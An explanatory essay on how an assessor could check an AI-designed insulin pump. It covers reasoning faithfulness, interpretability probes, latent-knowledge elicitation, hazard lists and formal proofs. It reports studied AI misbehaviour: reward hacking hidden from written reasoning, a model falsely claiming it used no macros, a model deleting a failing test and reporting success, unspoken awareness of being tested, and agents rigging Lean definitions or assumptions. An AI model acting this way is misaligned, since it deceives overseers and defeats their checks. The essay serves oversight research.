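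The model's reasoning is still worth reading, because when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, some of the reasoning has to happen in the text. METR (2025) describes a test in which two Gemini models could not disguise their reasoning on difficult science questions without a significant loss of accuracy. Designing an insulin pump takes far more than 40 minutes, so a model would struggle to keep its main reasoning about the design out of the text. But deciding to drop one awkward simulation from the report takes very little reasoning. An assessor can therefore expect the text to give a fair account of how the design developed, but should be much less confident that it mentions every shortcut.

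### The Google training run

Developers can make written reasoning less informative without intending to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which this happened. The run penalized reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that score well without doing the task properly, and the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about the ones it takes.

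Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, states that hacking-related words in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent during training, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

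The 61% refers to words, not shortcuts, so it is easy to misread. If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Someone tracking the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse, but reading the reasoning for each solution would still have revealed nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts.

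In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, Google found that mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The drop occurred in one small run that was not part of any production model, so the percentages are weak evidence about the model that designed the pump. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

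That policy may not be enough. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes an experiment in which a model had to work out whether an object would set off a detector and then briefly explain its answer. The researchers penalised the word "detector" in the explanation only, and looked for it in the reasoning. As the title reports, training pressure on the answer can also obscure the reasoning. A company that trains its model to write reassuring safety reports could therefore make the model's reasoning more reassuring too, even if nobody grades that reasoning.

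### The network's internal states

If a model leaves a shortcut out of its text, traces of it may remain in the model's activations. *Interpretability* is the study of these internal states. Activations are long lists of numbers, so researchers need tools to interpret them. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to detect one thing, such as whether the model is treating a conversation as a test. A *sparse autoencoder* splits the activations into thousands of "features", each of which tends to activate on a recognisable theme. An *activation verbalizer* describes the activations in ordinary language. In *steering*, researchers strengthen or weaken a pattern in the activations to test whether it affects the model's behaviour.

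In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic used these tools on two training episodes in which the written reasoning did not mention grading. In the first, the model had to complete a task without macros (small automated scripts). It used them anyway and added a line at the top of its script saying it had not. The verbalizer described this line as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". In the second, the model's repair broke a test that had passed before. The model deleted the test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the words in that session, and included "worry about 'penalized for deleting tests'".

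Anthropic states several limits of this evidence. It calls the phenomenon rare and did not test whether the internal reasoning about graders affected what the model did. In the second episode, the sparse autoencoder showed a feature for self-aware rule-breaking but none for awareness of the grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer, and suspects that its autoencoders may be too small to have learned the relevant feature. If so, an assessor who had only the autoencoder would have missed the model's awareness of the grader. The verbalizer's descriptions also need checking, because they are machine-written text.

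In 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated safety tests, Anthropic found similar signs that the model was treating the situation as a test, and in most of these turns the model had not written that it was doing so. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. In 465 ordinary coding sessions, with about 2,700 turns, it found such signs in only seven. When researchers took an early version of the model and weakened the patterns connected with being tested, misbehaviour rose moderately, which is some evidence that these patterns affect behaviour. The system card for the later Claude Mythos 5 reports that awareness of tests and graders is still significant and "not always verbalized".

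A correctly labelled feature can still be misread. Anthropic strengthened a feature it had labelled "unsafe and risky code" in a session where the model was searching for passwords it wasn't authorized to use. The model searched less because it became more likely to refuse the task as unsafe. An active feature for danger could therefore mean that the model is about to do something dangerous or about to stop.

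An interpretability team could examine the model that designed the pump while it writes that the valve is safe. If patterns connected with concealment were strongly active then, the assessor would want to know why. But the concepts in Anthropic's examples are broad, such as cheating or avoiding suspicion, and the assessor needs to know whether the third branch of the channel will crack in its ninth year. Researchers have no comparable set of examples from which to learn how a network represents a flaw that specific.

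### The training record

The training record covers the data, the rewards and the developer's changes during training. For the pump, it could show that the model's rewards came from the same flow simulator that the company now relies on. The assessor would then have good reason to repeat the calculation with a different simulator. The record is also the best place to check whether the developer ever penalised written reasoning. In the Google run, someone who saw only the final reasoning would have had no obvious way to tell that it had once been more open.

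Developers have traced some behaviour to its source in this way. Anthropic could not link the changes in Mythos Preview's misconduct to particular internal patterns, but simple searches of the training data for telltale phrases and commands sometimes found examples that had rewarded closely related behaviour. The stage of training that matters may differ between models. In Anthropic's model, cheating on tasks became more common after the initial training. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, however, found that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seem to come from its initial training on text combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team warns against applying this result to other model families, or even to future versions of Gemini.

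A training record explains the model's tendencies, but it can't show how the model reached its verdict on this particular valve, which it designed after training ended.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

It would be simpler if developers could train a model to report what it knows. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, explains why this is hard. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the video would look fine to a human, even though the AI might have worked out internally that the diamond was gone.

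Suppose the developers add a *reporter*, a component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where people know the answer, and reward it when it agrees with them. The problem is that two very different reporters would pass this training:

- A *direct translator* reports what the AI has worked out.
- A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would believe.

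They give the same answers whenever people are right, so the training cases can't distinguish them. They differ only when people are fooled, which is when the reporter would be most useful. If the trainers were fooled in a few training cases, the human simulator would score higher, because it reproduces their mistakes.

The same problem applies to the pump. Trainers could reward accurate reports about old valves that engineers have cut open, and the reporter might learn to report cracks, or it might learn to report whatever an engineer would conclude from the drawings. Only a reporter that had learned to report cracks would help with a branching channel that no engineer understands.

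*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) made some progress without using human labels. The method looks for a pattern in the activations that behaves as truth should, so that a statement and its negation receive probabilities adding up to one. Across six models and ten sets of questions, it was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model directly. But other features can behave this way too. When Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) added an irrelevant random word to each text, the method often found the word instead of the truth.

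*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes models trained to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in the question. True answers were easier to tell from false ones in honest settings than in dishonest ones, and the best probe recovered 89% of that difference, or 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. This is encouraging because it shows that a model can contain the right answer while giving the wrong one, and that a probe can find it. However, the researchers could measure how well the probe did because they knew every right answer. With the pump's valve, a wrong report and a right one would look the same until the valve failed. Anthropic's verbalizer produces much richer descriptions than these probes, but people can still confirm a description only where they have other evidence of what information the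 model contains.

### Using imperfect access

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much reading the model's reasoning helps. Of the same 1,000 designs as before, 900 are safe and 100 are not. Suppose the model notices the flaw in half of the unsafe designs, and in those cases mentions it 63.6% of the time, the rate for shortcuts at the end of Google's run. Reviewers then find a real warning in its reasoning for about 32 unsafe designs. Suppose they also find something that looks like a warning for 45 of the safe ones.

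If reviewers find a warning in the model's reasoning, the probability that the design is safe falls from 90% to about 58%. If they find none, it rises only to about 92.6%, hardly more than the model's own assurance achieved. The model never detected the flaws in 50 unsafe designs, so even if it wrote down every flaw it did detect, reasoning with no warnings would raise the probability only to about 94.5%, compared with 99.4% for the outside check.

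Even if an assessor could see all of the model's reasoning, a valve could still crack for a reason missing from it. This further weakens the thesis that trust depends on access to the reasoning.

A warning is enough reason to withhold approval until somebody has resolved it. At 58%, no assessor should approve an implant, and the company has to show that the warning was a false alarm. If the reasoning shows that the model deliberately concealed a fatal flaw, the assessor can refuse the design outright.

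More often, the reasoning will provide leads for the other checks. If the model wrote that stress concentrates at an inner corner of the channel, engineers should examine that corner first. If it abandoned its simulations at low battery voltage, technicians should test the pump under those conditions. These leads are useful even if the reasoning is unfaithful, because the engineers and technicians will check each one themselves.

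The assessor should also ask how the company chose the design it submitted. If the company generated ten pumps and sent the one whose reasoning contained no warnings, it may have selected the safest pump, or one whose problems the model didn't write down. Training on the warnings would be worse, for the reason Google's run illustrates. The company should keep the original reasoning for all ten pumps and give the assessor all of it. Even if none of it contains warnings, the assessor still has to use evidence about the pump itself to establish that it is safe.

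## Stating the safety claim and judging whether the design can be checked

Before anyone can gather evidence about the pump itself, somebody has to write down what the evidence should show. The company's target gives only the harm and the rate. A full claim might read as follows, with more invented numbers:

> In adults with type 1 diabetes and healthy kidneys, using insulin of 100 units per millilitre, the pump causes fewer than one fatal overdose per 100 million hours in each year of its ten-year life, provided its glucose sensor never reads more than 20% above the wearer's true blood sugar.

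Each condition is there because a pump could otherwise satisfy the claim and still kill people.

| Missing from the claim | How the pump could satisfy the rest and still do harm |
|---|---|
| Strength of the insulin | A clinic refills the pump with insulin five times as strong, and every correct valve movement delivers five times the dose. |
| Healthy kidneys | Failing kidneys clear insulin slowly, so doses that are safe one at a time build up. |
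| "In each year" | The pump kills nobody for nine years and runs at nearly ten times the target rate in the tenth, so the average stays under the target. |
| The ten-year life | The company tests the pump for two years, patients keep it for ten, and the valve cracks in the ninth. |
| The limit on sensor error | Paracetamol makes some sensors read too high, and the software doses for the false reading. |

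The sensor limit matters more than it may seem to. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a wearer's blood sugar by 40 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre), the software is set to target 110, and the wearer is at 110. If the sensor reads 190, the software delivers two units, and the wearer drops to about 30, which is low enough to cause a coma. The software would have calculated the dose correctly and stayed within an hourly limit of three units. If the sensor's error were only 20%, it would read 132, the software would deliver about half a unit, and the wearer would drop to 88, which is harmless.

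Conditions can also exclude deaths from the count. Suppose the sensor exceeds the 20% limit in one hour out of every 10,000, roughly once a year for each wearer, and one in 1,000 of those hours ends in a death. That is 10^-7 deaths per hour, ten times the target, but none of them counts against the claim because it covers only the hours when the sensor is within the limit. A company could make almost any claim true by adding enough conditions, so the assessor needs to know how often each condition will fail in real use and what happens to the wearer when it does. If the resulting risk is too high, the company should replace the condition with a requirement, for example that the pump stops dosing when two sensors disagree.

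The choice of harm needs the same care. A pump that never delivers insulin satisfies this claim because it causes no overdoses, but its wearers die of high blood sugar. The company therefore needs a second claim about too little insulin. The two claims conflict, because stopping the pump at every odd reading prevents overdoses but leaves some people without insulin.

### Who should write the requirements

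The model that designed the pump could turn this claim into detailed requirements within minutes, but it shouldn't do so alone. If its valve design does not account for fever, its requirements may well omit fever too, and then the checks will miss the problem. Chip engineers have long kept design and testing separate, but Lee and colleagues report many cases in which AI now generates both.

Models are also worse at listing the items that fit a rule than at judging whether each item fits. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one version the model judged each word separately, and in the other it listed all the words that fit. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and missing words lowered them as well as wrong ones. A model with 72 billion parameters scored 0.77 at judging and 0.48 at listing. With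 numbers and rules such as "is even", the same model judged perfectly but scored 0.79 at listing.

Having a model review the list did little to fix omissions. When two smaller models corrected lists of synonyms, they caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words that researchers had planted, but restored only 10% and 15% of the right words that had been removed. A reviewer can see a wrong entry and question it, but has to think of a missing one, which the author failed to do. GPT-5.1 seemed to do better on the word-and-rule task, restoring 64% of the missing words, but it also proposed additions to 54% of the lists that were already complete. The difference between these rates was too small to show that it was finding omissions and not simply adding words.

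All these models answered without reasoning first, though people normally use current models with reasoning. When the team let GPT-5.1 reason, its listing score on the word task rose from 0.67 to 0.98, probably because it could apply the rule to one word after another. Nobody has a rule that generates every way an insulin pump can kill, so a closer comparison is writing tests for a program from a prose description. On that task, reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 considerably but did not close the gap between judging and writing, and it did not help GPT-5.1.

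The team didn't study safety requirements, so its percentages are weak evidence about the pump. The program tests also failed by being too strict, whereas a missing hazard makes a specification too lax. The tests rejected correct programs, often because the model had worked out the wrong expected answer. But review has the same limit whatever the task or model, because even a reviewer with perfect judgement can only judge the hazards that somebody has named.

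It therefore makes sense for engineers, doctors, nurses and people who wear pumps to each write a list of hazards before they see the model's, because a list that looks finished can stop people from searching. Veteran engineers are especially useful, and Lee and colleagues warn that no improvement in the model will bring back their unwritten knowledge once it is lost. The model can then add its own hazards and judge every item on the combined list, since it is good at judging them. Asking the same model repeatedly helps less. In the study by Chen and colleagues, pooling ten attempts recovered at most 55% of the right entries.

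The company can also test the combined list against past accidents. If earlier implanted pumps harmed people because a seal failed, or because a nurse injected the refill under the skin instead of into the reservoir, a list without those hazards isn't ready. Chen and colleagues did something similar with the program tests, discarding every set that rejected a program already known to be correct. Wrongful rejections fell from 58–92% to about 5% or less, although only 5–39% of the sets survived. A hazard list that passes still covers only known accidents, and a new kind of valve may cause new ones.

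Where possible, the requirements should be general rules instead of lists of cases. Even the smallest model in the study scored 0.999 when it wrote the rule as a short program, compared with 0.26 when it listed the words. A rule such as "the valve closes within one second at any temperature from 10 to 45 °C" covers fever even if nobody thought to list it. However, even an exact rule can fail to capture what its author meant.

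### What an opaque design takes from a reviewer

Once the claim is written, the assessor can ask whether anyone could check the design against it. A reviewer can usually check an ordinary valve because they recognise its spring, plunger, seat and seal. Engineers have learned from decades of returned devices that a valve can fail when its spring weakens, its seal swells, or dirt holds the plunger off its seat. The designer can explain why they chose a particular spring stiffness, and the reviewer can work out when that reason would stop applying.

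Engineers have a standard method for this, called failure mode and effects analysis. They go down the parts list and ask how each part could fail and what would happen next. The pump's branching channel is a single piece, so the list has one entry, and no one has records of how such a channel fails.

Boundaries between parts also greatly reduce the work of checking a design. Suppose a device has ten parts, each of which can be in any of ten conditions, from new to badly worn. If the parts don't affect one another, a reviewer can examine them one at a time, which takes 100 checks. If any part can affect any other, the reviewer has to check 10 billion combinations, which would take more than 300 years at one per second. Real devices fall somewhere in between, and good designers try to keep the parts mostly independent.

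Reviewers of AI-designed wireless chips have already lost some of this help, but a much older circuit shows more clearly what can go wrong.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a real chip at the University of Sussex. The chip held a 64-by-64 grid of logic cells, and software could change what each cell did and which neighbours it took input from. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts in less than five nanoseconds, while even the faster tone takes 20,000 times as long to repeat, and many people thought the task was impossible.

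A string of 1,800 bits configured the chip's 100 cells. Thompson's program started with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the chip, fed it ten bursts of tone and scored the result. It then kept the best string and bred 49 new ones from the higher scorers, with a few random changes. At five seconds per test, testing 5,000 generations takes about two weeks, and the whole run took two to three weeks.

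The score measured only how far apart the outputs for the two tones were. Partway through the run, the best circuit swapped them, so the tone that had produced a high voltage now produced a low one. The swap didn't lower the circuit's score, and Thompson was happy with either arrangement. But a dosing controller scored the same way could deliver insulin when the wearer's blood sugar was low.

The final circuit looked perfect on an oscilloscope. To find out which cells it needed, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output. These paths included only about half of the cells and wires. He then had a program pick cells at random and hold each one at a constant value, leaving it that way if performance didn't suffer. This left 32 working cells (a popular retelling gives 37). Some of them had no connected path to the output, yet holding one of these constant severely damaged the circuit's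 performance. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

A reviewer working from the circuit diagram would have dismissed those cells as irrelevant. The diagram showed every connection but left out physical effects that the circuit had come to depend on. Engineers can normally ignore such effects because they use logic cells in ways that keep the effects from mattering, but Thompson's score did not reward the search for doing the same.

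Testing one cell at a time was also misleading. Some cells in a corner of the grid mattered so little that the automatic test detected no change when the program held any one of them constant, but the damage was obvious once it had held them all constant. Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope for minutes at a time to catch rare spikes. Small amounts of wear in several branches of the pump's channel could add up in the same way.

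The comparison with the pump is limited because Thompson's search ran on a real chip and could exploit any physical effect the chip had. The model developed the valve in a simulator, so the valve can't rely on effects that the simulator leaves out. It may instead rely on the simulator's mistakes, and the missing effects will first act on the valve when somebody builds it.

### Search and design

Alex Flint offers a general explanation for circuits like this in *Search versus design*. When people design something, they build a bit and then reorganise it into pieces that can each be described simply and accurately. A carpenter needs to know that a beam will carry the roof and won't bend, but not how the sawmill produced it. In search, a program generates candidates, scores them and keeps the best. The score doesn't normally reward pieces that people can describe, and the great majority of possible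 artefacts have none. Search therefore tends to produce things that people can understand only as a whole, if at all. Thompson wasn't surprised that his circuit had no separate modules, since nothing in his method favoured them.

Flint argues that people can only test the products of search from the outside, which he considers adequate for simple things but not for an aircraft. His main example is a neural network that sorts numbers and has passed every test. He would not let lives depend on it, because there will always be longer lists and larger numbers that nobody has tried.

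The example is less convincing than it looks, because a few lines of ordinary code can check every list the network produces by confirming that the numbers are in order and are the same numbers that went in. No wrongly sorted list will then get through, even if the network remains completely opaque, though sometimes the check will reject the network's list and leave the user without one. The pump's software can have a similar check on every dose, but the valve can't, because the first measurable sign of a crack may be the overdose itself.

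The distinction between search and design also doesn't neatly match the one between AI and people. Flint wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet discovered how to automate design. Models now write software with named functions and explanatory comments, so the pump's code looks like a product of design and its valve like a product of search. But Flint's descriptions have to be accurate as well as simple. If a comment reads "limits the hourly dose" and the code beneath it doesn't do that, the comment is worse than no comment, because a hurried reviewer may rely on it and skip the code.

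### Is checking easier than designing?

AI safety researchers have argued for years about how much people can check. Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the bleakest view in *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He argues that people could not check the plans of an AI powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Such a plan would rely on facts people don't know, since otherwise they could have made it themselves, and it would take effect through a world they only partly understand. Yudkowsky compares this to showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because that depends on physics they don't know.

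Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong about this and clearly overconfident. He argues that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. People can tell that a computer chip is fast, or that a physics theory fits the data, without being able to produce either.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, denies that this is true in general. He argues that people can check the properties they think of, but that the hard part is often knowing which properties matter. His example is also an air conditioner, a portable one with a single hose. It blows cold air at its owner and seems to work well, but it also pushes air out of the room through the hose, and warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. An owner who doesn't know about this won't check for it.

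A sudoku is the easiest case for Christiano. Filling in the grid may take an hour, but checking its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes takes a minute, whether the solver was brilliant, opaque or dishonest. Wentworth accepts that such problems exist. But he objects that computer scientists define NP problems as those whose correct solutions are quick to check, so examples from NP can't show that most real problems belong to it.

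Software is less clear-cut. Suppose someone has planted a flaw in the pump's code. The software measures time in milliseconds with a 32-bit counter, which returns to zero after 49.7 days. The reset erases the record of the past hour's doses, so the pump can deliver the full hourly limit a second time. A month of testing wouldn't reveal this flaw. Because one such flaw is enough to make the pump unsafe, a reviewer has to rule out all of them. So far, Wentworth seems to be right.

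But suppose another reviewer, human or AI, suggests setting the counter to just before it runs out and requesting two full doses. Anyone can then confirm the flaw in minutes. Christiano's view relies heavily on this, because people don't have to find every flaw themselves if AI reviewers can find and demonstrate them. He would also send back any program too tangled to read. Both are good answers, but an absence of reported flaws is evidence that there are none only if the reviewers have shown that they usually find flaws like this one.

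The valve is harder still to check. A technician can measure its flow directly, just as Yudkowsky's medieval observers could have felt that the air was cold. But the observers would have had much more trouble foreseeing the harm. Some early refrigerators used poisonous gases that leaked and killed people. The chlorofluorocarbons that replaced them seemed safe for about four decades before chemists worked out that they could destroy the ozone layer. The valve might also cause harm that is hard to foresee, though on a smaller scale. For example, insulin might slowly clump in a side branch where the flow is weak.

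None of this shows that Yudkowsky's argument applies to the pump. He is writing about plans that have to work on the first attempt, with everyone's life at stake. The pump company can implant a few devices, stop, and learn from what goes wrong. Failures would be terrible for the first patients, but the company would have time to correct the design.

There is some direct evidence, at least in mathematics, that checking a solution is easier than producing one. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt recent competition problems. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions, and marked 58% of the steps as correct. Each model then graded its own steps. On all but a few problems, the model graded a larger share of the steps correctly than it had got right when solving the problem.

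This supports Christiano only slightly. A model that approved every step without reading it would be correct about the steps it had got right, so its share of correct judgments would equal its share of correct steps. To do better, it needs only some ability to spot errors. The weaker verifiers in the study approved nearly everything, while GPT-5, the best verifier, averaged about 87% accuracy across correct and incorrect steps. Newer models are probably better at both writing and checking steps. The larger difficulty is that everything needed to judge a proof step is on the page or in known mathematics, while nothing comparable exists for judging how the valve will perform in its ninth year.

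Much of the dispute is about the word "easier". The assessor needs to know whether people can check the valve well enough to support a rate of 10^-8 per hour. Checking it may well be far easier than inventing it and still be beyond anyone's ability. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, makes a similar point about students who use AI for mathematics. Some checks take little effort but are limited, while others take nearly as much skill as doing the work. Osano advises students to delegate only as much as they can independently verify.

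### Reject what cannot be checked

An assessor can decide which designs to accept, so they don't have to settle the general argument. If a program is too tangled to read, the assessor can reject it without working out whether it is safe, and the company can write a clearer one. The rule is to reject any part of the claim for which no available check would be likely to expose an unsafe design.

The rule works best when applied to one part of the claim at a time. For the pump, the part of the claim that fails is the one about the valve's ninth year. The company could ask the model for a valve with recognisable parts, or claim a life of three years instead of ten and accept the risks of more frequent surgery. It could also place a plain, narrow tube after the valve to restrict the flow if the channel cracks. The company could check the tube without understanding the branches. However, a tube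 narrow enough to make a night-long leak survivable might be too narrow to deliver enough insulin for a large meal.

The rule also leads to deaths when it keeps a good design off the market. Suppose existing pumps cause three fatal overdoses per 100 million hours. Among 100,000 wearers, that is about 26 deaths a year, compared with about 9 for a new pump that just reaches its target, so refusing the new pump would result in about 17 or 18 more deaths a year. On the figures used earlier, 90% of designs like this one are safe, so most refusals would be mistakes.

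Whether refusing is still the better decision depends on how dangerous the other 10% are. If they kill at about 21 times the target rate, or 184 people a year, refusing makes no difference to the expected number of deaths. Refusing saves lives on average if they are more dangerous than that, but leads to more deaths if they are less dangerous. Nobody can confidently estimate how dangerous they are when nobody can predict the valve's failures. That uncertainty is a good reason to refuse, but it also means an assessor can't show afterwards that refusing was right.

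An assessor who applied the rule to everything would approve very little that is useful. As MIRI's essay points out, anyone who only wants an object that does nothing dangerous could use a sponge. The company can reduce the loss by scoring candidate valves on both how easy they are to check and how well they control the flow. Flint proposes research to help computers produce understandable designs as readily as they now produce opaque ones. The best valve that people can check will probably be somewhat worse than the best valve overall, and the company won't know how much worse until it asks the model for a checkable one.

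## Checking a machine-readable proof

The pump's dosing software is easier to check than its valve, because some of the software's requirements are purely mathematical. When the model supplies the software, the company can also ask for a formal proof that the software meets such a requirement. Every line of a formal proof has to follow from earlier lines by one of a short list of logical rules. A *proof checker* checks each line and rejects the proof if any line doesn't follow.

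As with a completed sudoku, it doesn't matter who produced the proof, because a dishonest model can't make an invalid step valid. The checker can be far simpler than the model. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points to a 300-line checker for the proof language Metamath, which a programmer could read in an afternoon. Much recent work uses Lean, a language in which people and models write both programs and proofs. Lean's checker, called the *kernel*, is thousands of lines long but still a small part of the system.

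Until recently, few companies could afford such proofs. Donaldson (2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 8,700 lines of code needed about 165,000 lines of proof. Adding one feature later took about a person-year of further proof work. AI models have made this much cheaper, and Donaldson considers the models of late 2025 a sudden, large improvement. The security company Trail of Bits reports in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) that Anthropic's formal proof of the theorem has 13 million lines. Nobody is going to read all of that, so anyone who relies on the proof depends on the checker.

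### Proving the dose cap

The pump's hourly limit, or *cap*, is 3 units of insulin. The software calculates each dose with one rule:

dose = the smaller of (the request) and (the cap − the insulin delivered in the last hour)

One morning might go like this:

| Time | Units requested | Delivered in the last hour | Room under the cap | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 9:20 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
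| 9:40 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10:05 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The theorem is that no 60-minute period, whenever it starts, contains more than 3 units. The proof assumes that requests are never negative, and goes as follows:

1. Before the first dose, the total for the last hour is 0, which is below the cap.
2. If the total is at or below the cap when a request arrives, the room under the cap is zero or more. The dose is then at least zero and no larger than that room.
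3. After the dose, the total is at most (old total) + (cap − old total), which equals the cap.
4. Until the next request, the total can only fall, as old doses drop out of the last hour. Step 2 therefore applies to the next request too, and to every one after it.
5. Now take any 60-minute period and find the last dose in it. The software counted every earlier dose in that period when it calculated the last one, so by step 3 they add up to no more than the cap.

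A Lean version is longer because it has to justify even small facts, such as that the smaller of two numbers is no larger than either. But it covers every possible sequence of requests, which testing cannot do. It holds no matter how the pump works out its requests, so an opaque neural network could make them without breaking the cap.

The wearer can still die even if the theorem is true. The cap may be too high for that person. If one unit lowers a small child's blood sugar by 150 mg/dL, it takes the child from 180 to 30, low enough to cause a coma, and the cap allows three units. A glucose sensor that reads far too high can cause the same harm in an adult without the dose exceeding the cap.

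The clock can also cause harm. The proof is valid, but it assumes that time only moves forward. The counter in the wearer's pump resets after 49.7 days, which lets the pump deliver the hourly limit twice.

A formal description of the counter as it really works would have caught the clock problem, because step 4 would have failed and somebody would have had to find out why. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) reports that using Claude to turn standard results in statistics into Lean similarly exposed assumptions that the textbooks had left unstated. Formalizing the design more carefully would not have revealed that the cap was wrong for a child, since that is a medical fact.

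### The trusted base

The *trusted base* is everything that has to be correct before the checker's acceptance tells the assessor anything about the pump.

| Part of the trusted base | How it could fail for the pump |
|---|---|
| The statement and its definitions | "Insulin delivered" leaves out the small doses the pump gives automatically at night. |
| The axioms, which the proof assumes without proving | One of them is the conclusion. |
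| The checker | A bug lets an invalid step through. |
| The compiler, which turns code into machine instructions, and the runtime, which supports the program as it runs | The software in the pump behaves differently from the software in the proof. |
| The hardware | One flipped bit in memory changes the stored cap from 3 to 7. |
| The match between the model and the world | The clock resets, the sensor misreads, or the valve cracks. |

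### Proofs of the wrong statement

Statements are often wrong even when specialists publish them. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to score AI models. The collections contained about 10,000 problems, including revised versions. Automatic checks produced 4,833 findings, and a computer could certify that something was wrong in 398 of them. These faults included statements with counterexamples and statements with conditions that nothing could satisfy. The figures don't give an error rate, because the versions overlap and many of the other findings are only warnings.

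Conditions that nothing can satisfy are especially dangerous, because any conclusion follows from them. Suppose the pump's theorem covered only records in which all doses are more than an hour apart and two doses fall within the same hour. No such record can exist, so the theorem would be true of every pump, including one with no cap.

A model can also change a definition until the theorem becomes easy. *FVSpec* (2026), a set of Lean challenges based on tests of real software, describes such tricks as "changing the question". *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a project run by a large group of AI agents in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed through a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. For the pump, a model could define the "hourly total" as the smaller of the insulin delivered and the cap. That total can never exceed the cap, however much insulin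 the wearer receives. Lean can list the axioms behind any proof, but this trick needs no extra axiom, so the list would look normal.

Not every study finds this behaviour. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems in English, which the models had to translate into Lean and solve. When a model did both jobs at once, the study found no systematic cheating, even with prompts meant to encourage it. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof.

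The results were different when the team had the model finalize its translation before proving the statement. GPT-5 then added assumptions in 107 of about 900 attempts, and more than half of the ones the team classified assumed the conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added any, but it mistranslated some problems at the start. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that a certain reading "would make the theorem trivial", and it used that reading anyway.

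The study tested 2025 models on short problems and let them give up. An agent under pressure to complete a long task may well behave worse, as the 34 shortcuts suggest. The study also gives a reason for people to settle the statement before the model starts on the proof. The model may then add assumptions, but software can find those by comparing two files. Mistranslations can be harder to detect because they can be consistent, and Kim and colleagues' AI judge missed some.

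Mistakes that make a statement too strong tend to get noticed, because nobody can prove the statement. *CompCert* is a compiler for the programming language C with a proof of its own correctness. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how AI agents moved it into Lean. One translated theorem had lost two of its assumptions. The agents found a counterexample, the kernel confirmed it, and the repaired statement included both assumptions.

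A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it makes the proof easier and nothing seems to go wrong. An assessor can look for this problem by deleting the cap from the code and asking the model to prove the same theorem again. If the model succeeds, the theorem never required a cap. This test would expose both the impossible record and the rigged definition of the hourly total.

### Axioms, compilers and hardware

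Unwanted axioms are easier to find. In another study that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs that Lean had compiled, because they relied on a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports twelve tasks in which a proof could inherit a forbidden axiom indirectly, from results already in the software project. An assessor therefore needs a list of every axiom the finished theorem depends on, because the model's own file may not show them all.

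A flaw that Trail of Bits found using GPT-5.6 shows why the list of axioms matters. A Lean function returned empty text according to its logical definition, but a full sentence when it ran as compiled code. A proof that used both results could conclude that the empty text was not empty. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the company produced a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem short enough to fit in a screenshot. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof had used an option that treats the compiled code's results as true, and this option appeared in the list as an extra axiom.

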